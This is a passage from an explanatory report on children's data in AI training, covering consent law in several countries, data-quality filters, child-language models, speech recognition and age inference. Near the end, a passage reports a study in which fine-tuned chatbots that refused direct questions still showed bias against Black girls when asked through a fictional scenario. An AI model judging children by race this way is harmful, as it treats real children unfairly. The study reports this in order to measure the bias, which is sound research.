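The claim that the whole contract is void is weaker. A minor in California can generally make a contract and then cancel, or disaffirm, it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Only the special cases in section 6701 are void without anyone cancelling them. A delegation of power usually means appointing someone to act for you, and it is a stretch to describe permission to train on a chat that way. It is also unclear whether a chat is property, or whether a girl lacks control of her words as she types them. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook*, which concerned the use of teenagers'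 names and pictures in advertisements, federal courts in California did not accept that Facebook's terms were void under the same section.

This distinction greatly affects the size of the class. If the terms are void, a user who was seventeen in November 2022 can join without having done anything. If they can only be cancelled, that user, now about twenty-one, may have lost the right to cancel by continuing to use ChatGPT as an adult. Judges are also reluctant to let a minor cancel a contract and keep its benefits. In *A.V. v. iParadigms*, American high-school students challenged the plagiarism checker Turnitin for archiving their essays. A federal trial court in Virginia held in 2008 that the students were still bound by the terms after receiving the benefits of the service. The court applied different law, but OpenAI can make the same argument about minors who received free help with homework.

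Even if the contract were void, the children would not automatically be entitled to money. They would still have to show that OpenAI profited unjustly from their data, and then put a value on it. The plaintiffs put the company's worth at over $1 trillion. If a court spread $1 trillion evenly over a training set of 15 trillion tokens, each token would be worth about seven cents, and a child who had typed 50,000 tokens would receive about $3,300. This calculation attributes none of the company's value to its engineers, chips or the rest of the business, and it values every token equally, whether it comes from a pasted homework question or a confession about an illness.

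The case is one of several. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints against the company on October 13 and 14. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, but they also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent. Florida, which sued in June, wants a court to stop OpenAI from processing minors' data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. States can ask for such orders without first winning an argument about whether a child's click counts as consent.

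These cases concern what children typed. An earlier suit against OpenAI challenged web scraping, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) called it the first significant legal test of the data collection behind many generative models. Even if the Hawaii plaintiffs win everything they ask for, nothing will change for Maya's photo, because neither she nor her father agreed to any terms with the developer.

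### Training without consent in Europe

EU law would cover the photo, but it does not necessarily require anyone's consent. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. The age limits for a child's own consent, which range from 13 to 16, apply only if the company relies on consent. Developers that scrape the web can hardly ask everyone, so they generally rely on another of the six grounds, legitimate interests.

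The legitimate interests ground has a three-step test. The company must have a lawful interest, such as building a language model. It must need the personal data for that purpose, so it fails the test if a less intrusive method would work. Then it must weigh its interest against the rights and interests of the people concerned, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The European Data Protection Board accepted in a December 2024 opinion that legitimate interests can justify AI training if a developer passes the test. The weighing includes what people could reasonably expect and safeguards such as removing personal details.

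The GDPR gives a child's interests extra weight but does not forbid training on children's data outright. A company that scrapes data can't weigh the interests of a child it doesn't know is in the data, so the most it can do is assume that children are present and protect everyone accordingly. Health information needs a stronger justification, often explicit consent, which the company does not have.

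In 2025 Meta said it would train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It said that it would rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis and that users could object. A consumer organisation asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop the training, and in May 2025 the court refused in a preliminary ruling. Meta's restriction to adult accounts protects a fifteen-year-old's own posts but not a child in her father's public photo, because it depends on the age of the account holder, not of the person in the picture.

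People whose data a company uses on this ground have a right to object. Maya's father could object to the use of a photo he posted. The parents of the boy beside her, a bystander in the photo, would first have to find out that it exists.

### Australia's draft code

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has proposed rules that come much closer to requiring consent for training. Its draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026) would let children consent for themselves from the age of 15. For a younger child, the company would have to get a parent's consent and take reasonable steps to check that the person consenting is the parent. It would also have to tell the child, in language the child can follow, what the parent agreed to and how to withdraw that consent.

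ADMA's *Online Children's Privacy Code Consultation*, an information sheet from a marketing industry body, adds that in some cases both the parent and the child must agree. One such case is when a company uses the child's information for a secondary purpose, meaning one other than the reason it collected the information.

The draft sets a different limit from the US rule. By default, a company could collect, use or disclose only the data strictly necessary to provide the service, so the limit covers the company's own use as well as sharing. OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) gives "service improvement" as an example of a purpose that is not strictly necessary, and training the next version of a chatbot would seem to count as that. The company could still ask for consent, but it could not bundle the request with others or deny the child the service for refusing. Even with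 consent, the use would have to be consistent with the child's best interests, and the consent could last no more than 12 months.

The twelve-month limit works better for an account setting than for a model. A company might train a model on a girl's chats in the third month, and that model would stay in use long after her consent expired.

The draft code covers family photo apps, school management systems and internet-connected baby monitors, even if children never use them. It also protects information "about a child", not only what the child supplies, so the boy next to Maya would have his own rights, and only his own parents could consent for him. But the code binds providers of certain online services when they provide those services, so the company that runs the album would have to comply, while a developer that only copied public pages probably would not.

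The consumer body ACCAN (2026) asked the regulator to explicitly include AI services and to raise the age for independent consent to 16. The regulator must register the final code by December 10, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Australia exposure draft of Children's Online Privacy Code signals tougher standards* (2026). No public report of its registration had appeared by December 5, and the draft leaves the start date blank.

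Canada took a softer approach in October. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026) is guidance that sets out expectations for organisations on consent, high default privacy settings and data minimisation.

| | Who decides for a 12-year-old? | A company trains its own model on the child's chats | A developer scrapes a parent's public photo |
|---|---|---|---|
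| US children's privacy rule | A parent, if the service is directed to children or knows her age | The general consent to collection and use covers it | The rule does not apply |
| EU's GDPR | A parent, if the company relies on consent | The company needs consent or another legal ground | Legitimate interests may be enough, with extra weight for the child |
| Australia's draft code | A parent, and in some cases the child too | The company apparently needs a separate consent, and the use must suit the child's best interests | The code binds the photo app but probably not the scraper |

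### Asking first

Some projects avoid these difficulties by collecting data only from people who choose to give it. In 2022 Monash University and the Australian Federal Police launched My Pictures Matter, which asks adults to donate photos of themselves as children. The researchers needed ordinary pictures of children to train software that helps police find abuse material among seized files. Donors could follow how the project used their photos and later change their consent or withdraw the pictures.

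This most fully addresses the problem of the child's later wishes, because the child has grown up and is the one deciding. But the researchers hoped for only 100,000 pictures, far fewer than the billions in CommonPool. Adults' childhood photos are also old, so a training set made only of them would include few examples of the clothes, rooms and cameras of today's children. Donors can consent only for themselves, not for the other children in a class photo. Withdrawing a picture does not undo training that has already happened.

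Britain has dealt with AI training on pupils' schoolwork partly through copyright. The Department for Education tells schools in England that pupils own the copyright in their original work. Schools must not let anyone train generative AI on it without permission, unless a copyright exception applies, and for a minor that permission must come from a parent or guardian. In August 2024 the department also announced a £4 million project to pool curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments for companies that build AI tools for teachers.

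Permission through copyright gives a family firmer protection than a privacy notice, since the school must ask before sharing the essay. But the parent still makes the decision. Anonymising the essay protects the child from being identified by removing the link between her and her work, which also makes her later wishes harder to respect. If she objects at eighteen, it may be impossible to tell which essay was hers. A scheme could securely keep a coded list of names, but then the essays would no longer be fully anonymous.

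Researchers who study how children learn to talk have faced the same question for much longer. The Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES) has shared transcripts and recordings of children's conversations since 1984. Contributing researchers obtain parents' consent under their own institutions' ethics rules, and the archive can restrict access to sensitive recordings. One of its best-known collections comes from Roger Brown's study at Harvard in the 1960s, which followed three children called Adam, Eve and Sarah. Eve was a toddler then and would now be in her sixties, and her parents could not have considered whether someone might train a language model on her speech.

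Under US guidance on research with human subjects, when a child participant reaches the age of consent, researchers who are still working with data that identifies her should ask for her own agreement, unless an ethics board waives the requirement. This is practical for a study whose staff keep in touch with the families, but much harder for an archive that strangers download decades later. The requirement does not apply once the data no longer identifies anyone.

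## What do models learn from children's writing and speech?

A child's words can affect a model only if they are selected for its training data. Much of what Common Crawl saves is repeated boilerplate, stray code, pornography or spam, so developers run a quality filter, a program that selects which scraped documents are good enough to train on. If the filter rejects a school newspaper article, the model learns nothing from it.

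### Whose writing passes the filter?

OpenAI used such a filter to choose web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from the company's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Most of the writers would have been minors, although teachers probably shaped some of the articles.

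The filter learns to tell two collections of text apart. One collection held 240 million words, in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. The other held 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl. For each new document, the software counts the words and short word sequences, multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

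score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is how often the first word or sequence occurs, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A phrase common in news reports, such as "officials said", would probably have a positive weight. The replica sorted 91.7% of its test material correctly.

A high score from the filter means only that a text resembles Wikipedia, published books and popular web pages. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. On essays from an English exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12), and the essay topic mattered far more. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

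The school newspapers scored below professional news. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored about 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added about 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which would count against an article about a river that begins "On Saturday our class".

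Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small, but they add up. A school's average score was about 0.01 higher if local homes were worth twice as much, if it had four times as many students, or if the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. The study's coefficients predict an average score of about 0.36 for a public school with 2,000 students in a fully urban county where half the adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. They predict about 0.22 for a public school with 250 students in a wholly rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

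How much that gap matters depends on what the developer does with the score. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 describes a kind of lottery, in which the company kept a document if a random number came out higher than 1 minus the score. For the distribution it used, this works out as:

chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−9

An article scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept. The chance was 1.2% at 0.36, the urban school's average, and 0.6% at 0.22, the rural school's. The urban school's average article was therefore about twice as likely to reach GPT-3, though the random selection would have dropped nearly all articles with either score. The calculation is only illustrative, because the coefficients explain 14% of the variation between schools and the sample covers only schools that used one website template.

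Gururangan and colleagues used the articles only to test the filter. They did not train a model on them or release the text, because the writers and many of the people they wrote about were minors, and the researchers had not asked for their consent. The study shows whose articles the filter would tend to drop, but not how leaving them out would affect a model.

Developers have since adopted a different kind of filter. For FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset from 2024, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 grade several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching schoolchildren. It then trained a small classifier on those grades and kept pages that scored at least 3. The results for GPT-3's filter do not apply here, because usefulness for teaching is different from resemblance to a newspaper. A report on Friday's basketball game might score well under the old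 filter and badly under the new one, while the river article might score higher under the new one with a paragraph on how litter harms fish. These examples are conjecture.

### KidLM and writing for children

A developer can also choose children's websites by hand. For *KidLM*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) began with Google searches, asked ChatGPT for similar sites and then read each site's description of itself. They collected more than 286,000 documents, or about 50 million words, from 21 sources on subjects such as science, animals and sport. They removed personal information and, where a site gave grade levels, tried to exclude material above sixth grade, around the age of 12. Most of the corpus is adults' writing for children, with only some articles by children, and the tests don't separate the two.

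Nayeem and Rafiei took RoBERTa, a general model from 2019, and continued its training on the new corpus. In this training, the software hides some of the words in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides.

To measure the result they used perplexity, which is the average loss on a text converted into a more intuitive number:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of 2%, its average loss is 3.9 and its perplexity is 50, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely options for each word. Lower perplexity is better. The test material was 40 documents per school grade from Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors have rewritten for younger readers.

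| Model | What it predicts | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (base) | A hidden word, from both sides | 32.22 | 24.86 | 58.70 |
| KidLM | A hidden word, from both sides | 21.35 | 20.52 | 30.63 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | The next word, from the left only | 105.60 | 88.45 | 65.81 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | The next word, from the left only | 189.05 | 182.74 | 131.98 |

KidLM, with 125 million weights, scores about nine times better on second-grade text than Llama 3, with 8 billion, but the scores are not directly comparable because the models had different tasks. In "our class picked up ___ along the river", RoBERTa and KidLM can use "along the river" to fill the gap, whereas Llama has to guess from "our class picked up". The two Llama models also split text into tokens differently, so their scores are not quite comparable with each other either.

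KidLM is most fairly compared with the model it started from, since both have the same size, task and tokens. The extra training lowered perplexity on second-grade text by about a third, from 32.2 to 21.4, and on fourth-grade text by almost half. It clearly helped the model predict what adults write for seven-year-olds, but these results are little evidence of how well the model would handle text written by seven-year-olds.

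A second version of the model, KidLM+, hid words at different rates: 15% of very common words such as "the" and "she", 20% of words on a standard list of easy vocabulary, and 25% of everything else. Its perplexity was slightly worse than KidLM's, but it gave much more positive answers when asked to complete questions of the form "why are [group] so" for 151 social groups. The average sentiment score was 19.9 for RoBERTa, 27.7 for KidLM and 62.4 for KidLM+. KidLM and KidLM+ learned from the same documents, so most of the improvement over RoBERTa came from the masking method.

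### Speech to children as training data

Children become fluent after hearing roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while developers train large language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion (Feng and Frank, 2026, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*). One possible explanation is that the way adults talk to children is unusually good teaching material, and if so, training on that speech should help language models too.

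Researchers can test such ideas in the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the larger standard corpus contains 29 million words from CHILDES (the archive of conversations with children), 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film and television subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, and some adult conversation.

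Most tests of grammar in this field use minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the pilot smiles" and "the pilot smile". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP is the standard English test, and Zorro is a version with vocabulary that suits young children.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared CHILDES with equally large samples of Wikipedia in three languages. They removed the children's own utterances, so the comparison is between adults talking to children and adults writing an encyclopedia. Their next-word models produced these scores:

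| Test | Trained on CHILDES | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro (English) | 76% | 69% |
| Subject–verb agreement, English | 60% | 71% |
| Subject–verb agreement, French | 64% | 80% |
| Subject–verb agreement, German | 69% | 81% |

The CHILDES advantage on Zorro came partly from sentences involving questions. About 40% of the English utterances to children are questions, so a model trained on them has seen many examples. Wikipedia's sentences are four times as long on average, which may explain why training on Wikipedia led to better results on agreement, because a long sentence often separates the subject from its verb. Neither kind of text led to better grammar in general.

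Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, got a similar result from larger samples. They trained separate GPT-2 models, a 2019 design that predicts the next word, on 29 million words from each of several sources. The model trained on CHILDES scored 78.3% on Zorro, about the same as the one trained on Wikipedia, while the one trained on the mixed BabyLM corpus scored 82.9%. The correlation between the models' and people's ratings of word similarity was 0.24 for the CHILDES model and 0.42 for the BabyLM model. Ordering the conversations from the youngest children to the oldest did not help.

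The conversations in CHILDES cover a narrow range. About 90% of the English material involves children aged two to five, and the average utterance has about four words. Feng and colleagues trained models on 29 million words of conversations that GPT-4 wrote, featuring children of different ages. These models did as well on grammar as models trained on CHILDES, and better on word similarity.

Some studies find that training on child-directed speech helps. The French-English study *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) reports that it improved grammar judgments in models that learned only one language, while training on Wikipedia was consistently better for tasks about meaning. The best-supported conclusion is that child-directed speech helps with constructions that are common in it, but that a varied mixture of text usually does at least as well overall.

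In the 2025 BabyLM round, the largest gains came from new model designs and training objectives. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track scored 58.3, while the organisers' best baseline scored 57.3. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the winning model's training data contained no child-directed speech. In the 100-million-word track, the winner scored 58.4, while a version of the previous year's winning model scored 63.0.

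Another 2025 winner, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), had a small model write stories and trained it on a larger model's grades for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this interaction improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of ordinary training. The grades came from Llama 3.1, so this gain didn't come from children's data either.

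Bazin and colleagues conclude that the influence of child-directed speech is mixed, and that models trained on 100 million words or fewer still fall short of people on grammar tests. They attribute this to children learning differently from language models, perhaps because a child notices who is speaking and what that person is pointing at. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round of the challenge. This track could show whether the English findings hold in other languages, although Bazin and colleagues note that the Dutch corpus contains very little transcribed speech.

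### One child's surroundings

Vong and colleagues tried to supply the visual context that the transcripts leave out. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), they used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking hours. They paired some 600,000 still frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

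Their model has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the image and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. If "ball" is often said while a ball is in view, the lists for the word and the object gradually become more alike.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures from Sam's recordings and checking whether it chose the matching picture. It was correct 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where chance would be 25%. A model trained on randomly shuffled pairs scored close to chance. CLIP, a general model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7% on the same task.

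The accuracy of Sam's model dropped to 34.7% on unfamiliar pictures of objects against plain backgrounds. It had learned to link some words to things, mostly as they looked in his own surroundings. The model also used written transcripts instead of sound, and the evidence comes from one boy. Nearly all the transcribable speech at his age would have come from the adults around him, so the study shows what a model can learn from what a child sees and hears, rather than from what a child says.

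Feng and Frank measured how much models specialize to one home. Using transcripts from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings from many families, they trained a separate small model on 100,000 words recorded around each of 16 children. Each model predicted new speech from its own household better than speech from the others. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, so a model gave the correct words about 1.7 times the probability when the speech came from its own household.

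Words missing from a model's own training transcripts accounted for nearly 95% of this advantage, but made up only 6% of the words in the test. These words may include names, family expressions and transcription mistakes. The advantage was still 0.46 bits on recordings made 6 to 12 months later. When the researchers kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from more children, the model got better at predicting the pooled speech of all the households but showed no clear gain in grammar.

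### Recognising children's voices

Recordings of children's speech have a more obvious use in speech recognition. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If a five-year-old says "he runned to the river" and the software writes "he ran to river", it has replaced one of the five words and dropped another, so the error rate is 40%.

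The number does not capture the problem in this example. "Ran" is better English, but a teacher or speech therapist needs to know that the child said "runned". *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), a study of Dutch children, describes giving the recogniser sample phrases from children, including misspelled words, to make it more likely to write down what the child actually said.

The same study cites error rates between 9.4% and 43% when Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, transcribes Dutch children's speech without any adaptation to children. OpenAI reported an error rate below 3% for adults reading English audiobooks. The results are not directly comparable, because reading aloud in English is about the easiest case for a speech recogniser.

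*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) offers a closer comparison because its recordings contain children and adults in the same conversations. Whisper made markedly more errors on the children's speech, which the study attributes to children's less stable pronunciation and to training data that probably consisted mainly of adult speech. The larger version of Whisper did better than the smaller one on both children and adults. In recordings of autism assessments, error rates were higher for children with more severe symptoms, both among those aged eight and under and among older children, so a single average for all children can hide large differences.

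Systems trained on adult speech can also miss children's speech altogether. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) measures errors in phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. One system trained only on adults left out 17.69% of them, often because it did not recognize the child's voice as speech. Whisper's errors were more often substitutions, at 10.32%.

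Adding children's recordings to the training data helps models transcribe speech. In the Italian study, fine-tuning on children's speech brought a model's output closer to human transcripts. For Dutch, fine-tuning and tailored prompts reduced Whisper's errors further, but the result doesn't show how much the recordings and the prompts each contributed. The system in the study of child-adult conversations, which learns to transcribe speech and label the speaker at the same time, had an error rate about 4 to 6 percentage points lower than the best alternative. Its error rate was lower for adults as well, so the gain cannot be due to children's voices alone.

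### The effect of children's own words

Most of these experiments mix children's language with language meant for children. KidLM's corpus contains both. Bazin and colleagues note that researchers often treat CHILDES as child-directed speech, although a significant share of it is children's speech. Feng and colleagues kept the children's utterances in their training data on purpose, because the adults' replies make little sense without them.

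Feng and Frank came closest to separating the two. For ten children in the BabyView recordings, they trained one set of small models on transcripts without the child's own speech and another on transcripts with the same amount of speech removed at random. They then measured how well both sets predicted new transcripts, in bits per word (the average loss with logarithms to base 2).

The models without the child's speech did worse for all ten children, at 9.76 bits per word against 9.50. This 0.26-bit difference means they gave the correct word about 16% less probability. Grammar scores on Zorro were almost the same, at 57.9% without the child's speech and 58.0% with random removal.

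So children's own speech helped prediction in a way that an equal amount of randomly chosen speech did not. There are at least two possible reasons. The test transcripts presumably include children's turns, and a model that has seen how children talk will predict those better. Removing one speaker also breaks up the conversation, leaving answers without questions. Neither would mean that children's speech makes a model better at language in general, and the unchanged grammar scores suggest that it did not. The models were also tiny, with about 17 million weights, and learned from conversations at home.

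The experiment does not cover writing. None of these studies trained a general model twice, once with children's essays, stories and posts and once with the same amount of comparable text by adults. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether articles like the river one would help a chatbot understand a twelve-year-old's misspelled homework question, or whether a model can learn enough about children from what adults write for them. It is also unclear how many such articles a model would need, and whether they would make a measurable difference among trillions of words from other people.

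## What do models learn about children?

Adults probably wrote most of the text about children in a training set. Parents ask for advice on forums, psychologists publish studies of toddlers, and reporters cover teenagers who commit crimes or win prizes. A quality filter like the one that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt, which scored professional news above school newspapers, increases the adult share further. A model can learn a lot about children from such text, but mostly what adults thought worth writing down.

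### How models describe teenagers

In *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI* (2024), Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues gave three language models 15 unfinished sentences, such as "At school, the teenager…" and "The teenager volunteered because they wanted…". Two of the models were English, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and the smallest Llama 2 from 2023, and the third was a small Nepali model. Each model completed every sentence 15 times, for a total of 225 completions per model, and the researchers sorted these by topic. They also asked 13 teenagers in the United States and 18 in Nepal, all aged 13 to 17, to complete the same sentences.

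| Who completed the sentences | Share of completions about social problems |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (English) | 30% |
| Llama 2 (English) | 29% |
| Small GPT-2 (Nepali) | 13% |
| Teenagers in the United States | under 4% |
| Teenagers in Nepal | under 1% |

Social problems include subjects such as violence, drug use and mental illness. About half of the English models' completions about social problems involved violence. Given the prompt "At home, the teenager", Llama 2 described a boy who is bullied by his mother's boyfriend and attempts suicide. Prompts about parties led to social problems most often, and prompts about work least often. The American teenagers wrote that the teenager eats lunch, writes in a notebook, sleeps or plays video games.

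The researchers also examined word embeddings, an older kind of model that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. In an English embedding built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl, more than half of the 1,000 words closest to "teenager" and its variants reflected social problems. In a Nepali embedding the share was 10.1%. The teenagers then rated how well 20 traits, such as "thoughtful", described people their age, and the ratings had almost no correlation with the English embeddings (0.02 and 0.06). With only 20 traits, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could have missed a moderate link.

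News coverage is a likely cause, since it rarely describes teenagers' ordinary lives. Many completions read like news reports, with a boy's age, his home town and what happened to him, and one included a photo credit to Getty Images. Wolfe and colleagues cite a 1999 analysis that found the Los Angeles Times included adolescents in stories about violence five times as often as adults.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only thirty-one teenagers took part, in workshops run by adults, and some may have avoided writing about drinking or fights, although two did mention alcohol. The Nepali model is small, sometimes produces clumsy text and was trained partly on Wikipedia, so its lower figure may reflect its training data as much as Nepalese attitudes.

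GPT-2 XL and the Llama 2 model in the test are also base models, which continue a text and lack the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The experiment does not seem to have been directly repeated on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which tested whether models treat Black girls as older than white girls of the same age. The models it tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both fine-tuned as assistants, according to Princeton CITP's *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias*. The models tended to refuse direct questions, so the researchers had them write profiles of two girls in a fictional scenario and then choose between the girls. The models then answered and showed bias against Black girls in every scenario, though the bias was much stronger in some models than in others. They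 generally showed none against Asian girls. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the models to avoid the direct question but had not removed the association behind it.

According to *AI amplifies gender bias for young women*, a March 2026 report from the communications consultancy LLYC, 56% of chatbot answers label young women "fragile", but "young women" can include adults.

To fix this, nine of the 13 American teenagers in the workshops wanted AI to show that teenagers differ from each other, and ten of the 18 Nepalese listed good qualities that it should mention. Most agreed that AI should learn about teenagers from teenagers. One American suggested that it search its past chats with them, a practice similar to the one the mother in Hawaii is suing OpenAI over.

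### Can a model write like a nine-year-old?

The Litkey corpus contains 1,922 texts by 251 German primary school pupils with an average age of 9.6. For each text, a child looked at a story told in six pictures about a boy, a girl and their dog, discussed it with other children for ten minutes and had half an hour to write it down. For *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?*, Woloszyn and Gagl (2025) gave OpenAI's models the corpus's eight picture stories and collected the same number of texts. One prompt was "You are a 9.6-year-old child. How would you describe this picture?" A second prompt added two children's texts about other stories as examples.

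The comparison rests partly on lexical richness, which measures how varied the vocabulary is:

richness = ln(number of different words) / ln(total number of words)

It equals 1 if no word ever repeats, and it falls as repetition grows.

| | Children | GPT-4V, told the age | GPT-4o, also shown two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per text | 111 | 189 | 83 |
| Different words in the whole corpus | 6,364 | 3,855 | 2,354 |
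| Richness | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Median words per sentence | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Correlation with the children's word frequencies | | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Nouns made up 30% of the children's words and 24% of GPT-4o's. The children also wrote "says" and "said" far more often than the models, because they told the story and included dialogue, while the models often began with phrases like "In the picture I can see". The models sometimes misidentified objects or invented the text on a poster. To compare meaning, the researchers trained word embeddings on each set of texts and checked whether the same pairs of words were close together in the children's embeddings and each model's. The correlation was 0.1 for GPT-4V and 0.2 for GPT-4o.

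Some of these differences come from the set-up. A single model wrote about 240 texts on each story, whereas 251 children with different vocabularies wrote the children's texts, so the children's corpus would be more varied even if each of the model's texts were a perfect imitation. GPT-4o wrote "girl" 1,240 times and the children 106 times, but the adults had told the children the characters' names, which the prompt did not include. The researchers switched from GPT-4V to GPT-4o because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the two examples alone. They also used spelling-corrected versions of the children's texts, so they did not test whether a model can reproduce a nine-year-old's spelling mistakes.

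Woloszyn and Gagl recommend against using language models as agents in children's education until someone builds models for children or finds better settings. They fear that pupils who get used to a model's repetitive wording will learn fewer words. The worry is reasonable, but their experiment measured only texts and did not test the effect on pupils. A tutor also doesn't need to write like a nine-year-old, as long as it can judge what a nine-year-old can follow.

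### Acting an age and knowing about it

In a 2024 experiment published in PLOS ONE, Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six and solve false-belief tasks. In the classic version, someone puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Most children start to answer correctly at around four. The simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their stated age rose. GPT-4 matched the development of real children more closely than GPT-3.5 did, though under some prompts it did better than a child of the stated age should.

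This is evidence of some knowledge of child development, but it may be second-hand. Psychologists have published false-belief results for decades, and a model that has learned from their papers that three-year-olds fail the task can fail it when prompted to imitate one. Stronger evidence would be a model predicting how children of different ages handle a task nobody had written about.

A model can also have such knowledge and not use it. In *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories*, Valentini, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked three models for stories for children aged three, four or five, then looked up the age at which people typically learn each word. For ChatGPT, that age averaged 4.64 years in the stories for three-year-olds, 4.63 for four-year-olds and 4.67 for five-year-olds. The other two models showed no steady rise with the requested age either. Published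 picture books averaged 4.6, so the stories were only slightly too hard overall, but the age in the prompt made almost no difference. These models are three years old, and newer ones may adjust better.

Examples seem to influence a model's writing more than a stated age does. GPT-4o wrote shorter, more childlike sentences when its prompt included two sample texts. In *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models*, Bhandari and Brennan (2023) gave two early open models the openings of old fairy tales. Longer openings led to longer sentences and to more insults and threats, like those in the originals. A developer who wants a model to sound like a seven-year-old would probably do better to supply texts by seven-year-olds than to tell it to be seven, which again raises the question of whose texts those are.

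### How a model infers that a user is a minor

A model can often estimate a writer's age because doing so helps it predict the next word. Someone who writes "my mum took my phone" is likely to continue differently from someone who writes "my landlord put the rent up".

Each clue changes the odds that the user is a minor:

new odds = old odds × (how common the clue is among minors ÷ how common it is among adults)

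As an invented example, suppose that one user in ten is a minor, so the odds that a given user is a minor are 1 to 9. If 30% of minors and 3% of adults mention a teacher who sets them homework, the odds for a user who mentions one rise to 10 to 9, or a 53% chance. A second clue, such as an account that is busy at four on weekday afternoons but quiet on school mornings, might double the odds to 20 to 9, or 69%. Multiplying the clues this way overstates the certainty because they overlap, since people with homework also go to school.

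*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, used GPT-4o mini to find Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written. The prompt lists a stated age, a mention of middle or high school, and a parent's control over the writer as very strong clues. Homework, exams, bullying and prom are moderate clues, and slang or an emotional tone is never enough without other clues. The model is told to answer "teenager" if a post contains a direct statement of age, one very strong clue plus one moderate clue, or at least three moderate clues.

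Under these rules, the girl who asked for help with fractions would not count as a teenager based on her homework question alone, since an adult learner might ask the same thing. If she added that her mother had confiscated her phone, she probably would count as one, although she is twelve and the instructions define a teenager as someone aged 13 to 17. Clues like these may separate schoolchildren from adults fairly well, but they are little help in telling a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old, the cutoff in the US children's privacy rule. The study used the answers to select posts and did not treat them as verified ages.

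*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a user is a minor from the conversation alone, without account details, faces or device data. The system first determines whether a conversation calls for an age estimate. If it does, the system returns a judgement (minor or adult), a confidence score and the parts of the dialogue that support the judgement.

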